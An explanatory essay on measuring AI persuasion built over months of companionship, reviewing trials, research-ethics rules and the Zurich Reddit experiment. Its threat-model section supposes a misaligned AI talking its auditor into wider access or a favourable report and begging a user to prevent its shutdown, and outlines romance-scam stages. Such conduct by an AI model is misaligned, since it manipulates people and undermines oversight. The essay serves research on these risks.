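# Estimating AI persuasion built over months and relationships when the direct experiment would be unethical

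## What slow, relationship-based AI influence is and why it is hard to test

Slow, relationship-based AI influence is a change in a person's beliefs or behavior that an AI system causes through weeks or months of contact and an emotional bond. These systems are chatbots, which use a large language model to answer what a user types. Companies market some of them, such as Replika and Character.AI, as companions, though most people who look to AI for company use a general assistant such as ChatGPT. In a survey of 2,028 UK adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a third said they had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily.

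Someone who has confided in a chatbot every evening for months might follow its advice on a loan, a vote or a medicine because of their bond with it rather than the reasons it gives. Nobody has directly measured how strong this effect is. Researchers have run many experiments on AI persuasion (changing what someone believes or does through communication), but these usually last minutes and end by asking participants their opinions.

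### The usual experiment

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran a large persuasion experiment. Participants, paid about £12 an hour, first rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100. Each then chatted with a randomly assigned partner: an AI instructed to persuade, a human persuader, or, as a control, an AI that kept to a neutral subject. The persuasive chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, and afterwards participants rated the policy again. The persuasive AI moved ratings about 14 points further than the control chat did, and 4.6 points further than champion debaters did. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two similar surveys with 19,145 people. The median participant who talked to a chatbot there typed 68 words.

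People who seek out political arguments with a chatbot differ from people who don't in age, in trust and in ways no questionnaire measures. Randomisation, which means assigning people to groups by chance, spreads those differences across the groups, so a large gap between the groups at the end most likely comes from the conversation.

Because studies use different scales, researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of answers in a group. If answers on a 0–100 scale have an SD of 25 points, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 SD. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that one openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes to a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, by 0.36 SD, or about half a point on their five-point scale. The same half-point shift would be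 a larger number of SDs in a group whose answers were closer together to begin with.

Non-use matters little in a 14-minute experiment but a great deal over months, when people skip days or delete the app. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to a chatbot, half never open it, and the average opinion in the whole group ends up 2 points above the control group's. The *intent-to-treat effect*, the average effect of being assigned, is 2 points. The *complier effect*, the average effect on those who used the chatbot because they were assigned to it, is 4 points, provided that the assignment had no effect on those who never opened it. Researchers can't simply drop the non-users, because the people who keep using a chatbot are not a random half of the group. They would use the intent-to-treat effect to estimate influence across all of a company's users and the complier effect to estimate it for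 a person who gets drawn in.

The usual experiment can overestimate or underestimate an AI's influence. Velez and colleagues point out that it estimates how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation is under way, and in ordinary use the subject may never come up. But participants also talk only once, to an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas a real assistant may remember its user and have months to influence them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect of one conversation had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they retested participants five to ten months later. They say it is an open question whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or compound it.

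### Length, attachment, cost and concealment

Four features separate the slow kind of influence from the usual experiment. They often travel together, but each can occur alone.

*Long-horizon influence* builds over weeks or months of repeated interaction. A fitness app that tells its owner every morning for a year to take the stairs could have this kind of influence without hiding its aim, recommending anything that costs money, or creating an emotional attachment.

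*Attachment* is an emotional bond, which shows when a person seeks contact, confides, and feels distress at separation. Two strangers who confide in each other on a night train and part sadly in the morning have formed some attachment, though neither has asked the other for anything. Kirk and colleagues measured attachment with weekly questions about how sad people felt when conversations ended, how well understood they felt, how far they relied on the AI, and how comfortable they were sharing personal matters. At the end of the month, they also let participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye, and 44% did. A *relationship-seeking* AI behaves like a friend or partner, displaying warmth, feeling and investment in the user, but the user may or may not become attached to it.

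*Costly behaviour* requires a person to give up significant money, time, safety or reputation. For example, a man might spend a lot of money on a used car after an hour with a salesman, even though he has no bond with the salesman and knows what the salesman wants.

In *covert persuasion*, the persuader hides their aim. For example, a shop assistant might steer a customer from one shampoo to another at the same price without revealing that they earn a commission. This takes less than a minute and costs the customer nothing. A persuader can also hide their identity while being open about their aim. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or a machine, but the partner argued its case openly.

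None of the four is enough to make influence manipulative. Manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reserves the word persuasion for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider sense, in which persuasion is any influence aimed at belief or behaviour, manipulation is one kind of persuasion, and deception is one kind of manipulation. Coercion, which forcibly narrows a person's options, falls outside this definition. A friend of twenty years who talks a man into seeing a doctor draws on the length of the relationship and the man's attachment without manipulating him, unless the friend invents a symptom to do it. Concealment comes closest to being manipulative, because Akbulut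 and colleagues count transparent goals among the marks of rational persuasion.

Counting manipulative tactics in transcripts may not be an adequate substitute for testing a model's influence on human participants. Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and, in one version, also told it to use tactics such as appeals to guilt and fear. In conversations about public policy, that version used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its responses, compared with 8.8% for the version given only the goal. But there was no detectable difference between the two versions in how many people changed their minds or agreed to sign a petition.

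### Four threat models

A threat model describes who might do harm, by what steps, and what those steps require. Slow influence has at least four threat models, and they don't all require the same features.

The romance-baiting scam is the best-documented example. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations and five victims, and they describe three stages. In the "Hook", workers send messages in bulk, often pretending to have the wrong number, and keep the targets who seem lonely and have money. In the "Line", they write to the target daily for weeks or months under an invented life story, and gradually reveal a supposed talent for investing. In the "Sinker", a senior operator moves the victim onto a fake cryptocurrency platform, allows some early winnings and even real withdrawals, presses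 for larger sums, and invents fees when the victim tries to get out. The scam needs all four features. It also suits automation, because the first two stages consist almost entirely of typing and occupied 87% of the staff in one division of about 300. Workers already used language models to draft and translate messages, though Gressel and colleagues had no report of a model running the whole Line stage alone.

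A company that wants to steer its own users has the advantage that they already come to it. It can change the chatbot's instructions or training to give some arguments or products more weight. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once. A subtler attempt would have to be hidden and, to change political views, would probably have to continue for a long time. It wouldn't need to change each person much, since a small shift across millions of users is a large effect overall. Changing what people buy may not even require a long relationship. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let people choose an e-book with a chatbot's help after secretly marking a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When the chatbot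 promoted those titles, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% of those using an ordinary search page. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent cut the figure to 40.7%.

Such a company does not need its users to be attached, but some already use attachment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with guilt appeals and similar tactics.

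Recruitment through companionship is more conjectural. Simon lists talking someone into a cult among the possible misuses of persuasive AI but doesn't explain how it would happen. A group could plausibly use friendly accounts to seek out isolated people, keep them company for some months and introduce the group's ideas as the friend's own. It might then ask for something small, such as attending an online meeting, and end by demanding savings, working hours or a break with family. The length of the relationship, the recruit's attachment and the size of the sacrifice are all essential here. Concealment matters mostly at the start, because recruits must eventually learn what they are joining.

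Finally, the AI system itself may have an aim. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that systems with misaligned objectives, meaning goals their makers did not intend, could sway the people whose job is to audit them. Such a system might work beside an engineer for months, ask for a harmless exception to a rule, and later ask for wider access or a favourable report that could put the engineer's job at risk. In this threat model, the person always helps the system at some loss or risk to themselves, but the influence need not involve a long relationship or deception. An auditor with no attachment to the system might give way to one misleading argument in an afternoon. A system might also openly beg a fond user to prevent its shutdown, relying on attachment without deceiving the user.

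### Which combinations trials have tested

Researchers have tested each of the four features, and several in pairs. To test cost, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and found that a chat with an AI raised the average gift to a charity by about 21 pence. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, got people to sign real petitions under their own names after about seven minutes. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested small sums of money together with a hidden goal, also in one sitting. On length, *Talk2AI* (2026) has records of 770 Italian adults who went through four waves of persuasive conversations.

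Other trials combine extended contact with closeness. Kirk and colleagues assigned people to four weeks of conversation with models that varied in how relationship-seeking they were. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either used Replika or played word games for three weeks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that three weeks with a flattering AI made people nearly as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days, and closeness depended more on the repetition than on how much the chatbot knew about them. None of these trials included a harmful request. Velez and colleagues used concealment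 in an eight-week field experiment.

| Length | Attachment | Costly behaviour | Concealment of aim | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four waves | – | – | – | *Talk2AI* |
| – | – | Up to £1, or a signature | – | Hackenburg and colleagues (donations); Hackenburg and colleagues (petitions) |
| – | – | A few dollars at most | Yes | Salvi and colleagues; Akbulut and colleagues (manipulation) |
| Five days to four weeks | Some | – | – | Kirk and colleagues; *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*; Ibrahim and colleagues; Akbulut and colleagues (advice) |
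| Eight weeks | – | – | Yes | Velez and colleagues |
| One week | Early trust | A harmless app | Yes | Gressel and colleagues |
| Months | Deep bond | A harmful request | Yes or no | None found |

The trial by Gressel and colleagues comes closest to filling the empty row. They told 22 volunteers that they would be texting two people for a week, but one of the two was an AI. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% (about ten people) did so for the AI, compared with 18% (about four) for the human. This comparison is loose because the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and the two partners recommended different apps. A larger problem is that every volunteer had the week of friendly conversation, and no group received the request from a stranger. The trial therefore can't show how much of the 46% was due to the relationship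 and how much any polite request would have produced.

An evaluator also can't fill the empty row by adding up the others, because the features may strengthen or weaken one another. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people at first rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than colder ones. By the twentieth session the lead had fallen to 4 points, while sadness at parting grew over the same weeks. Effects on opinions are also a poor guide to effects on actions. Across the 15 versions of the AI conversation in their first petition study, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how far a version moved opinions and how many signatures it won. Greater trust doesn't always lead to larger donations either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with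 an AI, with another person or with nobody. They rated the AI as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human adviser, but gave the same amounts regardless.

People form long relationships with chatbots outside trials, and researchers can follow them over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. But those users had chosen their companions, and nearly two thirds did not return for the second survey. Any change seen in the rest could come from the chatbot, from whatever led them to use it, or from differences between those who returned and those who didn't.

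The only way to test this directly would be a randomised trial in which an AI forms a bond with participants over months and then makes a harmful request, and the trial could succeed only by harming them. Research ethics rules prevent this, and Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues state that inducing real harm in human experiments is not defensible. Scammers and hostile systems don't follow these rules. Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that illegitimate AI persuasion in general will almost certainly be unethical, so an experiment that treats its participants decently tests something milder.

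## Checking a proposed study against research ethics rules

Suppose a university team wants to run the direct experiment. For six months, a companion chatbot will befriend 300 British adults, remember what they confide and check in with them every evening. Then it will ask each of them to invest £500 of their own money, which they may lose. The participants have agreed to "a study of AI companionship" and don't know about the request.

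The team has a US federal grant, so it must follow the Common Rule, the US government's policy on research with human participants. The rule also covers federally funded research abroad. Its text is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), and an October 2024 final rule in the Federal Register (2024) made no substantive changes. An institutional review board (IRB) must approve the study before it starts. The board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. University officials may stop an approved study, but they can't authorize one without the board's approval.

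### The protocol, clause by clause

Much of the review depends on whether the study carries more than *minimal risk*. Under §46.102(j), risk is minimal if the anticipated harm or discomfort is no likelier and no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The board would almost certainly put this study above that level, though the team might argue that people make bad £500 investments every day. If a fifth of the participants agreed to the request, 60 people would hand over £30,000 in total, and some of them would need their £500 for rent. Those who refused would still discover that someone had built a six-month friendship in order to ask them for money.

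Some low-risk studies are exempt from most of the rule. The exemption closest to this protocol, in §46.104(d)(3), is for "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse impact. The researchers must also have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. One example is asking people to divide a nominal amount of cash they have been given between themselves and someone else. This protocol lasts six months, which is not brief, and involves £500 of someone's own savings rather than a nominal sum from the researchers. The exemption also excludes deception about the nature or purposes of the research unless participants agree beforehand to be unaware of them or misled about them, and the team hasn't asked for that agreement.

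The protocol exceeds minimal risk, so it goes to the full board. Under §46.111, the board may still approve it if the researchers have minimised the risks and the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge expected from the study.

The team can fairly argue that the study is important, since nobody has measured this effect. The board also shouldn't count the risk that a scammer learns from the published paper, because boards should not treat the long-range effects of applying the knowledge as risks of the research. The team would have more trouble showing that it had not exposed people to unnecessary risk. If a request for £5 could answer much of the question, a request for £500 is hard to justify. The board might also decide that lonely participants are vulnerable to undue influence, which would oblige the team to add safeguards.

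These are matters of judgement, and a team that told participants everything might get approval. The hidden purpose is the bigger obstacle. §46.116 requires researchers to tell participants the study's purposes, duration, procedures and reasonably foreseeable risks, and that they can leave at any time without penalty. Researchers must also mention any extra costs where appropriate and, if the study carries more than minimal risk, explain whether compensation and medical treatment are available for injuries. The team's consent form leaves out the real purpose, the request and the chance of losing £500.

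A board can waive consent, or alter it by leaving out some of these elements, only if every one of these conditions in §46.116(f)(3) holds:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or alteration.
- If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the research without it in that form.
- The waiver or alteration will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
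- Whenever appropriate, participants will receive additional pertinent information afterwards.

The invented protocol may well meet the second condition, but it fails the first. Under these rules, a board can approve a study that is risky or deceptive, but not both.

Even a safer version would have a problem with consent. A board that alters consent instead of waiving it must keep the general requirements in §46.116(a). One of these is to give people the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part, and most people would want to know that their new companion was going to ask them for £500.

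### The consent dilemma

The problem can be set out as an argument:

1. The quantity of interest is how people respond to a costly request from an AI they are attached to, when they don't expect the request.
2. Telling them about the request in advance would change how they respond.
3. So a study that measures this quantity must leave the request out of the consent form, and needs an alteration or waiver of consent.
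4. A board can grant one only if the study involves no more than minimal risk.
5. A truly costly request, after months of growing attachment, involves more than minimal risk.
6. So no study that a board can approve will measure this quantity directly.

Premise 4 comes straight from the rule, but the others are open to argument.

There is some evidence against premise 2. In the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, the single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions a good deal, even though participants rated that chatbot 1.55 SD higher than the control chatbot on trying to persuade them. Participants had also been warned that they might encounter persuasive information, though Velez and colleagues list this warning among the reasons why the trial's overall result could understate what a company could do. Still, people risk nothing by changing their opinion about a policy. Someone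 who knows that a university has staged an investment request might refuse because it is a test, or agree because they assume a university wouldn't let them lose the money. The error could run in either direction, which makes it hard to correct for.

Researchers could also ask participants to consent to unspecified deception. The form would state that the researchers will mislead them about something and explain it at the end. This is more respectful than saying nothing, and the Common Rule allows it for brief and harmless interventions. For anything riskier, the form would still omit the study's purpose and main risk, so the team would still need an alteration of the consent requirements. The more serious problem is that participants can't weigh a loss they don't know is possible.

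A better design would disclose the risk and hide only the timing. The consent form could say that the study is about how companions influence spending, that the chatbot will at some point try to get the participant to invest up to £500, and that they may lose it. This arguably includes every required element of consent, so a full board could approve the study even though it exceeds minimal risk, if it thought the knowledge was valuable enough. By the fifth month, participants might have stopped watching for the request. But the warning might also lead them to treat the companion as a salesman from the first day and never become attached to it.

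For most people, companionship with a chatbot is not yet an ordinary part of life, let alone a request from one for £500. Few of the UK adults whom Kirk and colleagues surveyed turned to AI for company every day. Premise 5 is still open to the objection that a chatbot that befriends someone and then asks for money may be an ordinary risk, since companion apps sell subscriptions and fraudsters message people constantly. The board that reviewed the trial by Gressel and colleagues accepted a similar argument, finding the risks no greater than those of everyday online messaging, where people can't be certain who they are talking to. But that trial involved seven days of platonic chat and a harmless app.

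The definition of minimal risk also leaves open whose daily life counts. If it is the participants' own, a team could recruit people who are already often targeted by scams and claim that one more is nothing unusual. If common products set the standard, researchers could expose participants to more manipulation as those products became more manipulative.

A stronger objection to premise 5 is that the team could stop the payment as soon as a participant agrees to it. This would prevent most of the financial harm, though the participant might already have borrowed the money or sold something to raise it. The participant would also still have formed the bond and would still discover the deception. How much this helps the team's case depends on how harmful the board considers six months of engineered friendship by itself.

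The team could also argue that the study would put a few hundred people at risk but might protect millions. Boards weigh the importance of the knowledge when they decide whether a study's risks are reasonable, but the conditions for altering consent don't take it into account. A study that might prevent a great deal of fraud has to meet the same minimal-risk condition as a trivial one. This may be a flaw in the rule. But researchers are not impartial judges of the value of their own work, and under this protocol nobody would have asked the people who could lose money whether they accepted that risk.

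### Debriefing and the right to leave

In a debriefing, researchers tell participants what they did and why, and correct any false beliefs the study gave them. This works best when the harm is mainly a false belief. For example, researchers can tell a student who failed a rigged quiz that it was rigged. In the invented protocol, a refund would restore the £500 but would not undo an overdraft or a quarrel with a spouse about where the money went.

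People can form an emotional bond with an AI without holding a false belief about it. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues knew they were talking to an AI and still grew sadder at parting, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Telling them that their companion was a machine would have given them no new information. In the trial by Gressel and colleagues, participants believed that the AI was a person, so learning the truth in the debriefing could itself be a loss. The team recorded no adverse events, but one participant wrote after the reveal, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

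Beliefs can also outlast the conversations that produced them. In a pilot for their main trial, which ran for about a week, Velez and colleagues had their chatbot argue one-sidedly to some participants that social media benefits mental health whenever the subject came up. About eight weeks later, those participants still agreed less, by about 0.1 SD, that scientists consider social media harmful. To repair an effect like this, a debriefing would have to correct the specific belief as well as reveal the experiment.

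The right to leave is also weaker in a study of attachment. In most experiments, a participant who withdraws gives up only the remaining payments, but here they would also give up the companion. The stronger their bond with the chatbot, the harder it is to leave, so this right gives the least protection to the most attached participants, who need it most.

Payments can add to the pressure. Kirk and colleagues paid bonuses for completed weeks, and one of their weekly tasks for measuring influence was a discussion of the participant's willingness to stay in the study. Of the people who had at least one session, 91% stayed for the month. In research on attachment, such low dropout could mean that people found it hard to leave, although a board would normally find it reassuring and 93% of participants agreed that they enjoyed the study. In the seven-day trial, by contrast, 10 of the 32 people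 who enrolled left early, for lack of time or interest.

A team can make it easier for participants to withdraw by paying them for the time they have already put in and letting them keep some access to the companion chatbot afterward. It can also have a person, instead of the chatbot, ask participants every few weeks whether they want to continue.

### What boards have accepted

The boards at Yale and Columbia deemed the eight-week covert trial by Velez and colleagues exempt. At the start, participants were told how long the study would last, how much it paid and that they might encounter persuasive information, but not that the chatbot would argue against their own view of a universal basic income. The platform sent the team instant alerts about sensitive or unsafe exchanges. In the social media pilot, the chatbot also had instructions to stop arguing its position if a participant showed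 distress. If the boards relied on the exemption for benign interventions, they interpreted "brief" broadly, though the rule sets no limit in days. They may have reasoned that each intervention was only a sentence or two about an economic policy.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford each reviewed the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. Every conversation had a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants used it only for technical problems. Each week's debrief included educational resources on the subjects participants had discussed. At the end of the trial, the researchers explained its aims and offered resources on relationships between people and AI.

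The trial by Gressel and colleagues went furthest in deceiving participants. Its ethics board approved it on four grounds: the risks were no greater than those of everyday messaging, telling participants beforehand would have defeated the purpose, no method without deception was feasible, and participants would be debriefed immediately and could delete their data. These grounds closely resemble the Common Rule's conditions for altering consent.

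Gressel and colleagues screened volunteers for severe distress and ruled out links, media and contact outside the text chat. Software scanned for worrying keywords, and a research assistant read the conversations twice a day. After a moderate warning sign, the team would have paused both chats, phoned the participant the same day and offered to let them withdraw. After a severe one, it would have ended the session and sent the participant to campus counselling. No such event occurred. The team kept the study to seven days to limit the risks of attachment and deception, and used a harmless app because it could not ethically simulate a theft.

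These safeguards may also keep a trial from measuring the influence on some of the people it would work best on. Scammers look for lonely people, and some of those people may be left out of a trial because researchers try to screen out anyone in acute distress.

### The University of Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an AI experiment on Reddit users without their consent. It took place between November 2024 and March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers' bots made more than a thousand comments, as 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* revealed, and posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man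 opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers also falsely told the AI that users had given informed consent, iAfrica reported.

An ethics committee had reviewed the project, warned the researchers that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging", and recommended changes. The researchers did not follow the recommendations, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The university told 404 Media that the committee's decisions were "not legally binding" (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the university said its committees would review future studies more strictly.

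The researchers used the argument from social value in an email to the forum's moderators, quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. They apologised for breaking the rule against AI-generated comments but maintained that the topic was important enough to justify doing so. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that people who take part in a study provide a service, so researchers have to inform them of the risks, even low ones. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also call the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, but as their title suggests, they don't want such research to stop.

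Under the Common Rule, the committee could have insisted on its changes. It is less clear whether a board could have waived consent. Reading a comment in a debate forum carries little risk, so the experiment might have met the minimal-risk condition. But a fake trauma counsellor could mislead someone who needs a real one, and it is hard to square that with protecting participants' rights and welfare.

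The experiment also produced little that an evaluator can use. In a draft, the researchers reported that people marked their view as changed three to six times as often in response to AI comments as to human ones, but they then decided not to publish.

### Companies, Britain and the EU

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department conducts, funds or regulates. It generally doesn't cover a company that uses its own money to test a chatbot on its own users. The test might not count as research either, because the Code of Federal Regulations limits research to investigations designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". For example, a company that compares two versions of a companion chatbot to see which keeps more subscribers mainly wants to learn about its product.

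Some companies face other requirements. A university partner will usually need approval from its own board. The Common Rule also allows stricter state laws, and Maryland applies the federal standards to research with human participants regardless of who funds it. Consumer law applies more broadly. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company that tricked its users into a worthless investment could be committing fraud. But consumer and fraud laws don't require an independent committee to review an experiment before it begins. A company could leave out the £500 request and give millions of people a companion designed to deepen their attachment without putting the plan before a board.

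Britain has no single equivalent of the Common Rule for behavioural research outside health care. University committees apply their own policies and those of research funders, which generally allow deception if there is no good alternative, the risk is low and participants are debriefed afterwards. A British committee would probably reject the invented protocol too, but it would be relying on its own judgement rather than a specific clause. Data protection law in Britain and the EU also places special restrictions on information about health, sex life and political opinions, which people may confide to an AI companion.

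The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so the ban constrains companies more than universities.

### A version that could pass

To get the invented protocol through review, the team has to give up either the high stakes or most of the secrecy. If it keeps some of the secrecy, the study might change like this:

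| | Original protocol | Version that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Every evening for six months | Four weeks, with an end date known from the start |
| Consent | "A study of AI companionship" | Participants know that the companion is an AI, that it may try to influence them, and that the team will withhold part of the purpose until the end |
| Request | Invest £500 of their own money | Give up part of a £5 bonus paid by the study |
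| Participants | Any adult | Adults who show no severe distress at enrolment |
| Monitoring | None | A harm button, keyword alerts, daily checks by a person and rules for stopping |
| Leaving early | Ends contact with the companion | Full pay for time already spent, and optional access to the companion until the planned end date |
| Afterwards | Nothing | Debriefing, the option to delete data, and a follow-up call some weeks later |

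The team would still need the board to alter the consent requirements, but it could now make a reasonable case. Nobody can lose their own money, and a reasonable person is unlikely to need advance notice of a request for part of a £5 bonus. Reviewers have already accepted both main parts of the design in a study by Kirk and colleagues, which combined four weeks of relationship-seeking AI with weekly discussions about donating part of a £5 bonus. The board would probably examine participants' bond with the AI most closely, and might ask for a shorter study or a gentler ending.

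If the £500 matters more to the team than secrecy, the team can tell participants about the request, promise to compensate any losses, and ask the full board to approve a study above minimal risk. In either version, a randomly chosen half of the participants should receive the request from a chatbot they have never spoken to. The seven-day trial lacked this comparison.

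## Running a trial of attachment to an AI over several weeks

The four-week trial that Kirk and colleagues ran between April and June 2025 is the best model for the protocol that could pass review. The 2,028 participants talked with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an AI with one of five levels of warmth, with or without memory of earlier sessions, and to conversations about either personal life or UK policy. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered a follow-up survey after a month without further contact.

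### Varying the warmth

Researchers can make a chatbot warmer by telling it to be warm in the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, but participants can undo those instructions. In a simulated test, Kirk and colleagues had users ask a model to change its manner halfway through, for example by asking it to talk like a close friend. When models had only been following instructions, their warmth drifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. Over a month, a lonely participant assigned a cold chatbot could get it to act like a friend, and so receive the treatment meant for the other group.

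Kirk and colleagues used a *steering vector* instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and revises them through a series of layers before it produces the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the model's list at one of those layers. If h is the model's list and v is the vector, the later layers receive h + λv, where λ sets the strength and direction of the change. At λ = 1 the model becomes very warm, at λ = 0 it behaves as usual, and at λ = −1, which subtracts the vector, it becomes formal and distant.

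To find v, the team collected about 16,000 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was relationship-seeking, for instance because it joked, claimed to have feelings or showed an interest in the user's life. The other was distant. Training changed only v, not the model itself, until adding v made the relationship-seeking replies more probable and the distant ones less probable, and subtracting it did the reverse. This requires access to a model's internal numbers, so the team used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download.

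In a calibration study, 297 people rated the steered model's warmth, and their ratings rose linearly with the steering dose while the replies stayed coherent. When simulated users asked the model to change its manner, its score changed by less than a quarter of a point.

At λ = 0, though, participants talked to the ordinary Llama model, which they could still persuade to behave differently, so the main analysis compares the two warm doses with the two cold ones. Most of the effects that Kirk and colleagues report are therefore differences between a warm AI and an unusually cold one. The team also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model was about as warm as Llama at λ = 0.28. Making an ordinary assistant friendlier might change people much less than the trial's main figures suggest.

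More warmth didn't always produce more attachment. People found the AI most engaging, grew most attached to it and were most likely to see it as a friend at λ = 0.5, and all three measures were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel with robots that look almost human. Because the trial tested only five doses, the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. But a team that tested only a cold model and a very warm one would have underestimated the effects of a moderately warm one.

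The vector changed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as well as warmth. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, so some of the attachment may be a liking for being agreed with. To separate the effects of warmth and agreement, a team could train a second vector for agreement and vary it independently.

Instructions to a model can have side effects too. In their five-day trial of relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues told some models to tailor their replies to what they remembered about the participant. On the first day these models had nothing to remember, yet participants were already less inclined to take their advice than the standard model's (effect size 0.35). The instruction to personalise had probably changed the replies in some other way.

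Memory itself had little effect in either trial. Participants in the four-week trial did notice it. When asked whether the AI remembered earlier conversations, they gave it 84 out of 100 if it had a memory and 33 if it didn't. But memory didn't make the AI more likeable or engaging.

### Choosing the comparison

A team can compare a warm AI with a cold AI, no AI, another pastime or a single conversation. Without any comparison, the results can look dramatic. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues encouraged 89 people to use commercial chatbots for emotional support over five weeks, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. Perceived attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points in the encouraged group. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people with warm models scored only 6 points higher out of 100 on sadness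 at parting than people with cold ones. The two studies measured different things, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other. Still, a before-and-after rise includes the effect of talking to any chatbot, as well as any feelings that arise because researchers encouraged people to seek comfort from one.

In the Replika trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, the control group played word games, which took the same ten minutes a day as the chatbot and also involved text, but offered no company. After 21 days, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano found no overall difference between the groups in social health, which covers things like a sense of belonging and satisfaction with relationships. But the trial had 183 participants, or about 90 in each group if the split was even. A simple comparison of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference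 of 0.4 SD and would usually miss one half as large.

Ibrahim and colleagues used both kinds of comparison, assigning people to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. The extra groups require more participants, but they make it possible to separate the effect of having an AI to talk to from the effect of how the AI behaves.

Kirk and colleagues had no group without AI, which limits what they can conclude about wellbeing. They randomised people to warm or cold models, so they can say with some confidence that warm models did no more for people's emotional health than cold ones (a difference of 0.00 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). They also randomised the topic of conversation, and people who talked about their personal lives ended the month in slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 SD, than people who debated policy.

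It is less certain whether a month of talking to an AI is better or worse than hardly talking to one. Kirk and colleagues compared their participants with the people who had only one conversation, but they did not randomly assign people to the two studies. Someone willing to sign up for 21 sessions may have more free time, or like chatbots more, than someone who signs up for one. People who debated policy for a month finished with slightly better emotional health than the one-conversation group (by 0.09 SD), and people who discussed personal matters finished with about the same emotional health as that group. A team could get a firmer answer by recruiting everyone for the full month and then choosing at random who has only one session.

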